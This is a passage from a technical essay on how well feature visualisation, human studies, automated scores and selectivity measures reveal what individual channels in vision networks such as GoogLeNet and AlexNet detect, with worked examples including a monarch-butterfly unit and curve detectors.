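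*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as for the channel's top-activating photographs, instead of searching for the highest activation. This discourages the repeated patterns that often fill pictures made by older methods, because repetition produces far more high values than a photograph does. In the paper's user study, the resulting pictures were easier to understand than those from older methods. However, incidental details from the photographs can also appear in the pictures, such as the grass behind a bird when the channel responds to its beak. To reduce this, *VITAL* gives more weight to activations that contribute to the channel's response, which helps to the extent that its estimates of those contributions are right.

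### Whether synthetic images take the same path as photographs

A synthetic image could activate a wheel channel strongly, but by a different route through the network than an actual wheel. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) checked for this in GoogLeNet in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used the units of the last layer because each stands for one ImageNet category, so what it responds to is known. If the network processes the synthetic image for "cat" the way it processes photographs of cats, the image should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers.

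For each layer, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images. This is 1 if the activations rank in the same order for both images and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They then rescaled the correlations so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same category, and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different categories.

The similarity between synthetic images and photographs of the same category was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a photograph of a cat had about as much in common with the synthetic cat as with a photograph of a pizza.

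Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthetic image may have different colours and edges from a photograph, so low similarity in the earliest layers would not be a concern. But similarity stays low in layers where the visualisations appear to show parts of objects. In those layers, a synthetic cat with the right parts should be more similar to a photographed cat. They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

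I think this is good evidence about the output units of one network under one visualisation method. It is weaker evidence about channels in the middle layers, which the check didn't cover. An image for a channel in layer 4c passes through fewer layers before reaching that channel, so there are fewer places where its route could differ.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can completely change its visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on natural images.

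### What the extreme images can guarantee

*Don't trust your eyes* also contains a theorem about how much a viewer can learn from a channel's most extreme images. The theorem treats the channel as a function *f* that assigns every possible image an activation between 0 and 1. It generously assumes that the viewer knows exactly which image has the highest activation, which has the lowest, and what the two values are. The viewer can then use any rule to predict *f* for all other images.

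For every rule and every *f*, there is another function *f′* with the same two extreme images and the same two values, for which the prediction *D* is badly wrong somewhere:

$$\sup_x \,\big|f'(x) - D(x)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

A viewer who ignores the images and always guesses the midpoint between the minimum and maximum activation is never wrong by more than half that range, so the images cannot guarantee any improvement on that guess. Knowing that *f* is a neural network, even one trained in the usual way to minimise its errors on data, doesn't help. By a second theorem, the viewer cannot even be sure of telling whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. These limits don't apply if *f* is known to be very simple, such as a straight line with one input. Knowing that *f* changes slowly is also enough for telling which of the two is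 closer.

Two hypothetical channels illustrate the idea behind the proof. Both respond most to the same perfect wheel and least to the same patch of sky, but only one also responds to clocks, almost as strongly as to wheels. Their extreme images are identical, so nobody can tell the channels apart by looking at those images.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that visualisations of real channels usually mislead. The image on which the prediction fails may also be one that no camera would take. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them, and always together with other methods such as top-activating photographs.

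### Asking people to predict a channel's response

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiments on how much the pictures help in practice for channels inside a network, again GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a channel very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and participants had to choose the one that activated it strongly. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

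The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 per cent with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. They were also nearly four seconds faster on average with photographs. Without reference images they were close to chance. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 91 per cent with photographs. Experts did no better than people who had never worked with neural networks.

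Photographs have some advantage in this test because the two images to choose between are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that natural images are what people want to understand anyway. They also found that participants did worse with fewer pictures, which matters because publications often show only one. Participants who saw a single strongly activating photograph, and no weakly activating ones, were right only 73 per cent of the time. With a single synthetic image, the figure was 64 per cent.

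These results are encouraging for anyone who reads channels by eye, but the task is easier than naming what a channel detects. A participant who thinks "wheel" and one who thinks "circle" both make the right choice if the other photograph shows a meadow. Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible to find out how helpful the pictures could be at best. They admit they were often surprised that participants had found the correct image at all.

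Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that requires a more exact idea of what a channel detects. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the channel and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel strongly. Someone who knows that a channel responds to dogs' eyes and not to the whole face should do well. Synthetic images should be especially useful, since they are meant to isolate what causes the activation.

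| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Participants chose correctly 60 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the channel, probably because channels tend to respond to whatever stands out in a photograph. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible gives 63 per cent. Seeing the pictures raised participants' accuracy by about seven percentage points from the original 60 per cent. Carelessness does not explain their scores, because the two first authors also took the test and did only one to six points better.

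The square may have been too crude for some channels. It was always the same size, and in some photographs the two positions changed the activation by almost the same amount. People did better when the difference between the positions was larger. Even so, these results are a problem for the premise that pictures show what drives a channel, because people can usually recognise the kind of photograph that activates it but often can't tell which part is responsible.

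### Nine networks, and less extreme photographs

All of these experiments used one network from 2014. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the first task, the choice between two photographs, for nine networks. They chose 84 units at random from most of the networks, 767 units in all, and collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people. About 76,000 of the responses passed checks for careless answers.

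With photographs as reference images, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for all nine networks. They did worse with synthetic images for every network where the researchers tested such images. Larger networks were no easier to read than small ones, and training on 400 million images instead of about one million made no difference either. The two most modern designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. The vision transformer compares patches of an image with each other instead of sliding filters over it.

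The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks, a ResNet-50 and a version of it trained the same way as CLIP. They had been taking the two photographs from the extreme ends of each unit's range. Now they took one from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile and the other from the matching percentile at the opposite end. The reference images stayed the same.

Performance fell sharply at the first step. With synthetic reference images, it was already close to chance at the 99th percentile, which is still a very strong activation. A photograph at that level ranks around 13,000th in ImageNet's training set, ahead of nearly 1.3 million others. Units that people found easy at the extremes did not reliably stay easy in the harder versions.

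The harder task could be unfair if a unit responds to one thing at its highest activations and to something else below them. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations in 15 GoogLeNet units has a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. They take this as a sign that a unit behaves similarly throughout its range. This doesn't prove it, because the subject of a channel can also widen gradually, as it does in CLIP's Trump channel. In either case, people who have seen only the top images don't know how the channel responds to the great majority of photographs.

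### Why 80 per cent is less than it looks

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in the task of choosing between two photographs. Participants see weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones, so they can find the right answer by elimination. If all the weakly activating images show maize and one of the two new photographs does too, the other must be correct.

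To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. If the task required understanding the unit, people should have been right half of the time. They were right 60.0 per cent of the time for the ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer.

With the proper reference images, people had scored 83 per cent for the ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for the transformer. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves 23 points for the ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, and note that this reverses the ranking. However, the ResNet-50 had less room above its baseline. For both networks, the gain is about 57 per cent of the distance from the baseline to 100 per cent, so I wouldn't conclude that either is easier to read. But a score of 80 per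 cent reflects much less understanding than a comparison with 50 per cent suggests.

### The labour of reading a whole network

Two experts answered 4,096 questions about 256 channels in one layer of AlexNet. A ResNet-50 has about a hundred times as many channels, 26,560 in total, counting the output of every convolutional layer. The first layer has 64, and the four stages after it have 1,408, 3,584, 10,240 and 11,264.

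If a person needs two minutes to look at a channel's pictures and write down a label, labeling every channel in a ResNet-50 takes 885 hours, or 22 working weeks. That gives one opinion per channel, with no check on whether it is right. Two minutes may also be too few. In a user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants took 25 minutes on average to describe what two units responded to and then estimate where each would be active in ten images. At that rate, the whole network would take more than 5,500 hours.

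Measuring how readable each channel is would take more people. The 2023 experiments collected about 170 responses per unit. At that rate, 26,560 channels would need 4.5 million. Most purposes require fewer, because the 170 includes both kinds of reference image, the harder versions and all the rejected answers. Zimmermann and colleagues considered 30 valid answers per unit sufficient for one kind of reference image, or about 800,000 in all. They estimate that GoogLeNet, with roughly 7,000 units, would need over 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000. At the same price per response, a ResNet-50 would cost about $100,000.

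Testing whether a label is correct can cost even more. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that checking one label for one unit would cost about $600 if three people looked at every image in the dataset. Checking one label for every unit in a ResNet-50 would cost $16 million.

Most of these images contribute little to the result, however. Oikarinen and colleagues use an automatic model to guess which images matter most, show people mainly those, then correct statistically for the uneven selection. They also account for online workers answering wrongly about 13 per cent of the time. Together, these changes reduced the cost of their study from $108,000 to $720, or about $4 per label. At that rate, a ResNet-50 would cost roughly $106,000. A large company could afford this, but few researchers could, and they would have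 to pay again for each new network.

### Showing only the clearest channels

Since nobody looks at every channel, authors naturally show the ones that readers will understand. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* illustrates the 512 channels of GoogLeNet's layer 4c with four captioned examples, for palm trees, wheels, dogs on leashes and houses. Readers can click through to all the others, but most publications don't offer that.

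The way examples are chosen greatly affects what they prove, though the pictures may look exactly the same. Twenty clear examples hand-picked from 1,000 channels prove only that at least 2 per cent of the channels are clear. If the twenty had been drawn at random and all had been clear, we could be 95 per cent confident that at least 86 per cent of the channels are.

Borowski and colleagues tested whether selecting channels by hand matters in practice by comparing channels that Olah and colleagues had picked out as particularly interpretable with channels chosen at random. People did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not statistically significant for either photographs or synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues conclude that selection is a minor problem.

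I don't find this very reassuring. Only ten people took part, and they were already right over 90 per cent of the time with photographs, which left little room for a difference. The task also didn't require anyone to name the channel, and channels usually get into publications because they have a clear name. Much stronger evidence came later, from a method that can find the easiest and hardest channels in a network without testing people.

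### Scores that replace the viewer

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, let a computer program take the test instead of people. Their Machine Interpretability Score uses DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. The program compares each of the two new photographs with the strongly activating reference images, *E*⁺, and with the weakly activating ones, *E*⁻. Let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the average similarity of a photograph *q* to the images in a set *E*, and let

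$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

This is positive if *q* looks more like the strongly activating images. If *q*⁺ is the correct choice and *q*⁻ the wrong one, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. The constant α determines how quickly the probability moves away from one half. The researchers set it using 5 per cent of the units that people had already judged. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such pairs of photographs.

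Suppose the correct photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating images and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones, and the wrong photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.4. The difference is 0.3 for the correct photograph and −0.05 for the wrong one, so the program favours the correct photograph by 0.35.

Across the units from the 2023 experiments, the correlation between this score and people's performance was 0.80. Even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because 30 answers per unit give a rough estimate of how well people do. For the averages of whole networks, the correlation was 0.98.

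Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to make predictions about units that nobody had tested yet. From these, they selected the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in both GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50. The average scores were 0.99 for the easy units, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the hard ones. They tested all of these units on 236 new participants, whose results came close to the predictions. A paper that showed only the 42 easy units would therefore give readers the opposite impression of a network from one that showed only the 42 hard ones.

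A program can also score every unit. Zimmermann and colleagues used one to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54. The best units scored about the same in every network, and the networks differed mostly in how many of their units were nearly unreadable.

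However, a high score doesn't mean that a channel detects anything useful. The units of a ResNet-50 with random weights score well above chance before any training, apparently because their top images match by colour. The score rises to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training data, then declines as the network becomes more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and plain shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise.

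The score also has the weaknesses of the task it automates. The program, like people, can choose by elimination. The usual version tests only the extremes of a unit's range, although the researchers also calculated one for slightly less extreme photographs. Researchers still use the score. *Complete or Sparse* (2026), for example, applies it to a VGG-19, a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers.

Other recent scores directly measure how similar a channel's top images are to each other, without asking anyone to choose between two photographs. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses a model such as CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers, and takes the average similarity across all pairs of images as the channel's "clarity". To find polysemantic channels, it divides the images into two groups and measures how much the groups differ.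 In tests with over 218 people, these scores correlated above 0.74 with human judgements. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows that a related score is reliable only for large differences. People agreed with its ranking of two units 93.5 per cent of the time when the units' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance, when they differed by less than 0.1.

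The scores don't always lead to the same conclusions. The SemanticLens study found that a ResNet-50 with more extensive training had clearer channels than the standard one, whereas the Machine Interpretability Score fell over most of training. The SemanticLens result covers only the second-to-last layer and the Machine Interpretability Score result covers the whole network, so they may both be correct. It is too early to say whether training generally makes channels easier or harder to read.

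All of these scores depend on whether a channel's images look alike or have similar subjects. A channel that responds to wheels, clocks and dinner plates could score well because its images all show round things, but "wheel" would still be the wrong label. The AlexNet channel for wheels, legs and paws would probably score badly, even if its images have something in common that people haven't noticed.

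Colin and colleagues therefore went back to human participants but gave them harder tasks. They asked people to click on the place in a new photograph where a feature is active, or to describe the feature in their own words. Neither task can be solved by eliminating wrong alternatives. So far they have tested only vision transformers, and only features that a second network extracts from many units at once, not single channels. Of the six networks, people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but they were worst at locating those features and their descriptions of them agreed least.

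## When a channel deserves to be called a detector

A channel's top images show only its strongest responses, however well someone reads them. Whether the channel in the ten-photograph example "detects wheels" depends on how much of its ranking has to be right. Researchers have set very different requirements, which partly explains why they disagree about whether networks contain detectors.

### Four measures of selectivity

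The usual measures compare a unit's activations on images of one class, *A*, with its activations on all other images. Precision over the top 60 is the simplest:

$$P_{60} = \frac{\text{number of images of } A \text{ among the top 60}}{60}$$

This is the measure for which Zhou and colleagues set a bar of 75 per cent.

Class-conditional mean activation selectivity, or CCMAS, uses averages over all images. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience:

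$$\text{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

Here *A* is the class with the highest mean activation, μ<sub>A</sub> is that mean, and μ<sub>¬A</sub> is the mean over all other classes. Morcos and colleagues first average each channel's whole feature map. A score of 0 means the unit is equally active on average for every class, and 1 means it is active for only one class.

Recall at perfect precision is the share of *A*'s images that activate the unit more strongly than any image outside *A*:

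$$R_{100} = \frac{\big|\{x \in A : a(x) > \max_{y \notin A} a(y)\}\big|}{|A|}$$

If this value is 1, a single threshold separates the class from everything else without error. Neuroscientists call a hypothetical nerve cell with this degree of selectivity a "grandmother cell".

Informedness combines recall with specificity, which is the share of images outside *A* that stay below the threshold:

$$J = \text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

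A unit that fires at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Researchers usually report the highest score across thresholds.

The four measures give different scores to the channel from the ten photographs:

| Measure | Score for "wheel" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Precision over the top four | 0.75 | The wall clock is among the four |
| CCMAS | 0.40 | The mean is 6.04 with a wheel and 2.56 without |
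| Recall at perfect precision | 0.40 | Only the bicycle and the car outrank the clock |
| Highest informedness | 0.60 | At a threshold of 1, recall is 1 and specificity is 0.6 |

The scores can differ much more. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) construct two extreme cases in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. The first unit responds to a single image and nothing else, so it has a CCMAS of 1 even though it misses every other member of the class. The second responds strongly to everything, but slightly more strongly to one class, which gives it perfect precision and a CCMAS of only 0.06.

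Similarly, of the channels that Gale and colleagues measured in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the one with the highest CCMAS (0.75) had only five images of the relevant class among its top 100.

A preference for one class can even arise without training. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes face-selective units in networks with random weights. A simple classifier given the output of one such unit distinguished faces from other objects noticeably better than chance. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* also reports units selective for particular objects in the last convolutional layer of a random AlexNet. These units cannot have learned to detect anything, so a statistical preference by itself is weak evidence about a channel's role.

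### A butterfly unit that misses most butterflies

Gale and colleagues ran the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then measured 233 of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer and about 5,000 units in the two fully connected layers that follow.

The main example is unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer. It is not a channel, because it produces one number for the whole photograph instead of a feature map, but it shows how misleading top images can be. Of its 60 top-activating images, 59 show monarch butterflies, and its CCMAS is 0.92. Anyone looking at those pictures would call it a monarch detector.

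However, the photographs include 1,241 monarchs, so the 59 are about 5 per cent of them. The others are spread over the unit's whole range of activation, and 72 do not activate it. AlexNet classified those 72 correctly too, so it can recognise a monarch when this unit is inactive.

A lower threshold catches more monarchs but also lets in more of the other images. Gale and colleagues report that at the threshold with the highest informedness (0.82), over 99 per cent of the images above it show something else, but their counts imply slightly less. Since 72 monarchs have an activation of zero, recall cannot exceed 94 per cent, so with an informedness of 0.82, at most about 12 per cent of the other images are above the threshold. Those images then make up no more than 98.7 per cent of everything above the threshold, which still sounds very poor for a detector.

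None of the units in these layers separated a class perfectly. The best recall at perfect precision was 8 per cent, for another monarch unit, whose precision over its top images was 97 per cent. This measure is strict, because one mislabelled photograph or similar-looking butterfly near the top can greatly lower a unit's score. But Gale and colleagues found much the same pattern when they allowed 5 per cent of the images above the threshold to be wrong.

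### Results for convolutional channels

The convolutional channels did worse than the fully connected units. For the best channel, 77 of the top 100 images belonged to a single class. Zhou and colleagues, whose count was more favourable, accepted any theme that fitted the pictures, whereas Gale and colleagues accepted only ImageNet's own classes.

The study also used synthetic images for all 256 channels in the layer. Each channel had a panel of 100 images, made with a second network that keeps them realistic. Five or six people looked at each panel and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of the viewers said yes for 11 of the channels (4.3 per cent).

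This figure probably underestimates how many channels have a clear subject. The instructions were to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. The test also missed many units with a known subject. Each unit in AlexNet's output layer stands for one ImageNet class, yet people reached the same level of agreement for only 59 per cent of them.

The 11 channels that passed were not necessarily selective either. People mostly agreed on what to call them, but the name they chose matched the class of the most strongly activating photograph only about a third of the time, and never the class with the highest mean activation. For example, people saw dogs in channel 183, and its top photograph was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

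AlexNet is an old network, so Gale and colleagues also examined channels in VGG16 and GoogLeNet that an automatic labelling method had matched to buses. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 from the three bus classes.

| Network and training data | Channels with the label "bus" | Buses among a channel's top 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, scenes | 7 | 8 to 53 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 17 | 0 to 41 |
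| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 25 | 0 to 58 |

None of these channels reached 75 per cent. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the channel that best matched buses according to the labelling method had no buses among its top 100 images.

On average, though, all 49 channels responded more strongly to buses than to other things, some by a wide margin. The best VGG16 channel had a mean activation of 158 for buses and 15 for everything else. Its top 100 images included 53 buses, whereas a random 100 would usually include none. Gale and colleagues are right that this channel responds to many things besides buses, but it would also be wrong to call it unselective.

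*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a more favourable example. Channel 150 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 trained on scenes responds to aeroplanes, although the training data had no label for them. Bau and colleagues tested the channel on ImageNet, which was not used to train the network, by checking whether the highest value in the channel's map exceeded a fixed threshold. The average of recall and specificity was 85.6 per cent, which corresponds to an informedness of 0.71. They chose this channel as an illustration, so the result is weak evidence about the typical channel, but it shows that a single convolutional channel can carry a lot of information about an object.

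### Why rare classes produce so many false alarms

A unit can be highly informative about monarch butterflies even when 98 per cent of the photographs it fires on show something else. Suppose a unit with the same informedness as unit 1199 fires on 90 per cent of the 1,241 monarchs and on 8 per cent of the 720,295 other photographs. Because there are so many more of the other photographs, it would fire on about 57,600 of them and only about 1,100 monarchs.

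| | Photographs | Unit fires | Unit stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 1,241 | 1,117 | 124 |
| Everything else | 720,295 | 57,624 | 662,671 |
| Total | 721,536 | 58,741 | 662,795 |

The channel's informedness is 0.90 + 0.92 − 1 = 0.82, but 57,624 of its 58,741 alarms (98 per cent) are wrong. The other images outnumber the monarchs by 580 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

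The phrase "false alarm rate" makes this harder to see because it can mean two things. It normally means the share of other images that trigger an alarm, which is 8 per cent here. Gale and colleagues define it that way, but the figures of 96 per cent and more in their results are the share of alarms that are wrong.

The unit's output is still useful. A photograph chosen at random has a 1 in 581 chance of showing a monarch. That chance rises to 1 in 53 if the unit fires and falls to about 1 in 5,300 if it doesn't. A later layer that combines several such units could identify monarchs reliably.

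For half of its alarms to be right at the same recall, the unit could fire on only 1,117 of the other photographs, or 0.16 per cent of them. Very few units inside a network could do that for one class in a thousand. If Bau and colleagues' aeroplane channel has a recall and specificity of 85.6 per cent, and two of ImageNet's 1,000 equally large classes are aeroplanes, then almost 99 per cent of its alarms are wrong.

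So the share of false alarms at the most informative threshold is a poor argument against calling a channel a detector. Low recall at strict thresholds is a better argument, because the rarity of the class doesn't affect it in the same way. Unit 1199 responds more strongly to some images without monarchs than to most images of monarchs.

### When the dataset has no label for the concept

ImageNet's labels name whole objects, one per photograph. A channel that detects wheels, fur or stripes has no matching class, so a test based on these labels can only compare it with classes of objects that have those features.

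Suppose a channel detects wheels perfectly, and wheels appear in every photograph from 40 of 1,000 equally sized classes and in no others. Tested as a detector of school buses, the channel has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0.96, so its informedness is 0.96, and its CCMAS is 0.92. But 39 out of every 40 alarms, or 97.5 per cent, count as false because they come from bicycles, lorries and the other wheeled classes. Its top 60 images would probably contain only a few school buses.

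We therefore can't tell from Gale and colleagues' figures whether a unit is a poor detector of an object or a good detector of a feature that the object shares with others. They suggest that unit 1199 responds to unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes. Their results are strong evidence that hidden units don't detect ImageNet classes, but much weaker evidence that channels don't detect parts or textures. The tests with annotated parts are more relevant to that second question.

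The wheel channel also shows a flaw in informedness, which hardly penalises the label "school bus" for being far too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures for such flaws. They took a correct set of labels for a unit and either deleted half of the positive labels at random or added an equal number of wrong ones. The score from a reliable measure should fall in both cases.

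Many measures of how well a label fits a unit do not fall when the label becomes too broad or too narrow. Precision over the top images stays the same when the label becomes too broad, because if those images all show pets, they also all show animals. Recall stays the same when the label becomes too narrow. Two other measures stay almost the same when the label becomes too narrow: the difference between mean activations, which is the numerator of CCMAS, and the average of recall and specificity, which ranks labels exactly as informedness does. (The paper swaps the terms "precision" and "recall".) These failures occur mainly with rare concepts, because the many images without the concept hide any change.

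Five measures passed both tests, including IoU, the correlation between activations and labels, and the F1 score, which is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

for a precision of *P* and a recall of *R*. F1 is high only if both are high. At the threshold set by its top 60 images, unit 1199 has a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.05, so its F1 score is only 0.09.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well the measures identify the correct label for units whose role is known, such as output units. Correlation did best, while F1 and IoU did only slightly better than the average of recall and specificity, so passing the two tests doesn't always make a measure much better.

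### Curve detectors

The strongest case for calling a channel a detector is for curves, a much simpler subject than butterflies. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying ten channels in layer 3b of GoogLeNet, each of which responds to curves at a particular angle. They wanted to show that curves themselves cause the response, that many kinds of curve do so, and that the channels don't respond to any other important subject.

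Feature visualisation always produced curves, even when the optimisation rewarded the images for being different from each other. The photographs that most strongly activated one of the channels, number 379, also showed curves, but many of them were of clocks, so the channel could have been detecting either curves or clocks.

Cammarata and colleagues drew their own curves, without a clock's dial, hands or numbers, and recorded the activations as they systematically varied the angle and radius. Some of these drawings raised a channel's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference.

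They then tested drawings that were almost curves. Two straight lines that met at a corner activated the channels only weakly, and the activation rose steadily as the corner became rounder. This is much better evidence than a comparison with unrelated images, because a channel that responded to any shape at the right angle should have responded to the corners as well. When they rotated photographs that activated one of the channels, its response faded and the channel for the next angle began to respond.

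Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images without a curve, without seeing how strongly each one activated channel 379. The images covered the channel's full range of activations. Nearly all of those with high activations were curves. The results were less clear for weak activations, although a closer look at what had caused them often revealed a faint curve that Cammarata had overlooked.

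These weak activations matter because they are by far the most common. The channel is active in about 11 per cent of cases, usually only slightly. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each case by how strongly the channel responded, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the total. The channel seems to respond weakly or not at all to most of the images they would label as curves. They suspect that labelling errors partly explain this, so they published no precision or recall figures. As a result, nobody knows how the best-studied channels in any vision network would score on the measures that Gale and colleagues used.

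The remaining evidence comes from the weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) explains that the curve channels receive their input mainly from channels for lines and simpler curves in the layer before. The positive weights lie along a curve, so each short piece of a curve in the right place adds to the activation. Later channels use the curve channels' output to detect circles and spirals.

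If this account is correct, we should be able to build a curve detector from it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did so in *Curve Circuits* (2021) by setting the weights of a small network by hand. The artificial channels responded to drawn curves much as the originals do, over a range of angles and radii. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, there were around 50,000 weights, the person who set them did not look at the original ones, and the copy did less well with colours and textures. The experiment therefore confirms the main mechanism but not every detail of what the original channels do.

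These tests have different weaknesses. A regulariser can make a synthetic image look more natural than the channel requires, photographs can contain whole objects, such as clocks, as well as curves, and drawings can miss a second subject that nobody thought to draw. It would be a strange coincidence if all the tests and the weights pointed to curves but the channels detected something else. Olah and colleagues still don't rule out a rare second cause of activation. The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in angle or radius can shift the activation by several standard deviations.

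Later work has qualified the claim that the ten channels together cover every angle. Cammarata and colleagues had already noticed gaps, and thought that other channels, which have two preferred angles, helped to fill them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) repeated the test with drawn curves and found detectors for some of the missing angles in combinations of channels. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the separate channels are partial views of one continuous representation of a curve's angle. Neither result suggests that the ten channels respond to something other than curves.

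### Why eyes and faces are harder

Angle and radius describe most of what matters about a simple curve, so a short program can draw thousands of examples and near misses. Eyes, however, vary by species, gaze, lighting and how far the lid is open, and it is unclear which near misses to test. Buttons, camera lenses and dark spots on fur are all reasonable candidates. Olah and colleagues suggest using a three-dimensional model to test a dog-head channel from different directions, but acknowledge that such tests take far more effort for complex subjects.

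Curve channels also have two advantages that most channels for eyes or faces lack. They are only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers can trace their weights back to the input. And the ten channels are roughly rotated copies of each other, so someone who understands one largely understands the rest.

Even channels that respond to curves become harder to label one layer later. Channel 406 in layer 4a seems to detect upward-facing curves but, confusingly, also responds at two other angles. The photographs show that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant, so Cammarata and colleagues prefer to call it a detector of tilted circles.

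They also say that they understood the basics of the curve channels at first glance, and that this is usually possible. Later tests confirmed their first impression, but curves were an unusually easy case. Many first impressions of AlexNet's part channels did not hold up.

### What each standard allows one to say

Gale and colleagues consider what counts as a "detector" to be partly a matter of terminology. They suggest that a reasonable standard might require a threshold at which the unit fires on more than half of a category's images and most of the images it fires on belong to that category. None of the results they report for AlexNet's hidden units meets this standard, though they don't give figures for every threshold. The table applies this standard and the others to a channel that might detect wheels.

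| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| At least 75 per cent of the top images show wheels | The channel's strongest responses in this dataset are mostly to wheels |
| The mean activation is higher for images with wheels | The channel prefers wheels on average, possibly because of a few images |
| Informedness is high | The channel's activity is evidence of a wheel, but most alarms may still be wrong |
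| Precision and recall are both above one half at the same threshold | The channel is a usable wheel detector on this dataset |
| Precision and recall are both 1 | The channel is active for wheels and nothing else in this dataset |
| Drawn wheels activate it, near misses do so less, and the weights explain why | Wheels themselves cause the response, rather than roads or vehicles |

Saying without qualification that a channel detects wheels requires both the fourth and the last kind of evidence. A channel can respond to wheels for the right reason and still miss most of them. Another can have high precision and recall because it responds to the vehicles around the wheels.

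## Matching channels to labelled image regions

To test whether a channel detects wheels, researchers need images in which somebody has marked the wheels. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled a dataset in which people had outlined and named over a thousand kinds of thing. They then wrote a program that compares these outlines with the feature maps of every channel in a layer, so nobody has to look at the channels. This method labelled the 49 "bus" channels that Gale and colleagues later examined.

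### How Network Dissection works

The dataset, Broden (for "broadly and densely labelled"), merges five older collections and has 1,197 concepts in about 60,000 images. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, while most other labels are accurate to the pixel. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names.

| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
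| Scenes | 468 | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | 491 |
| Parts | 234 | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 |

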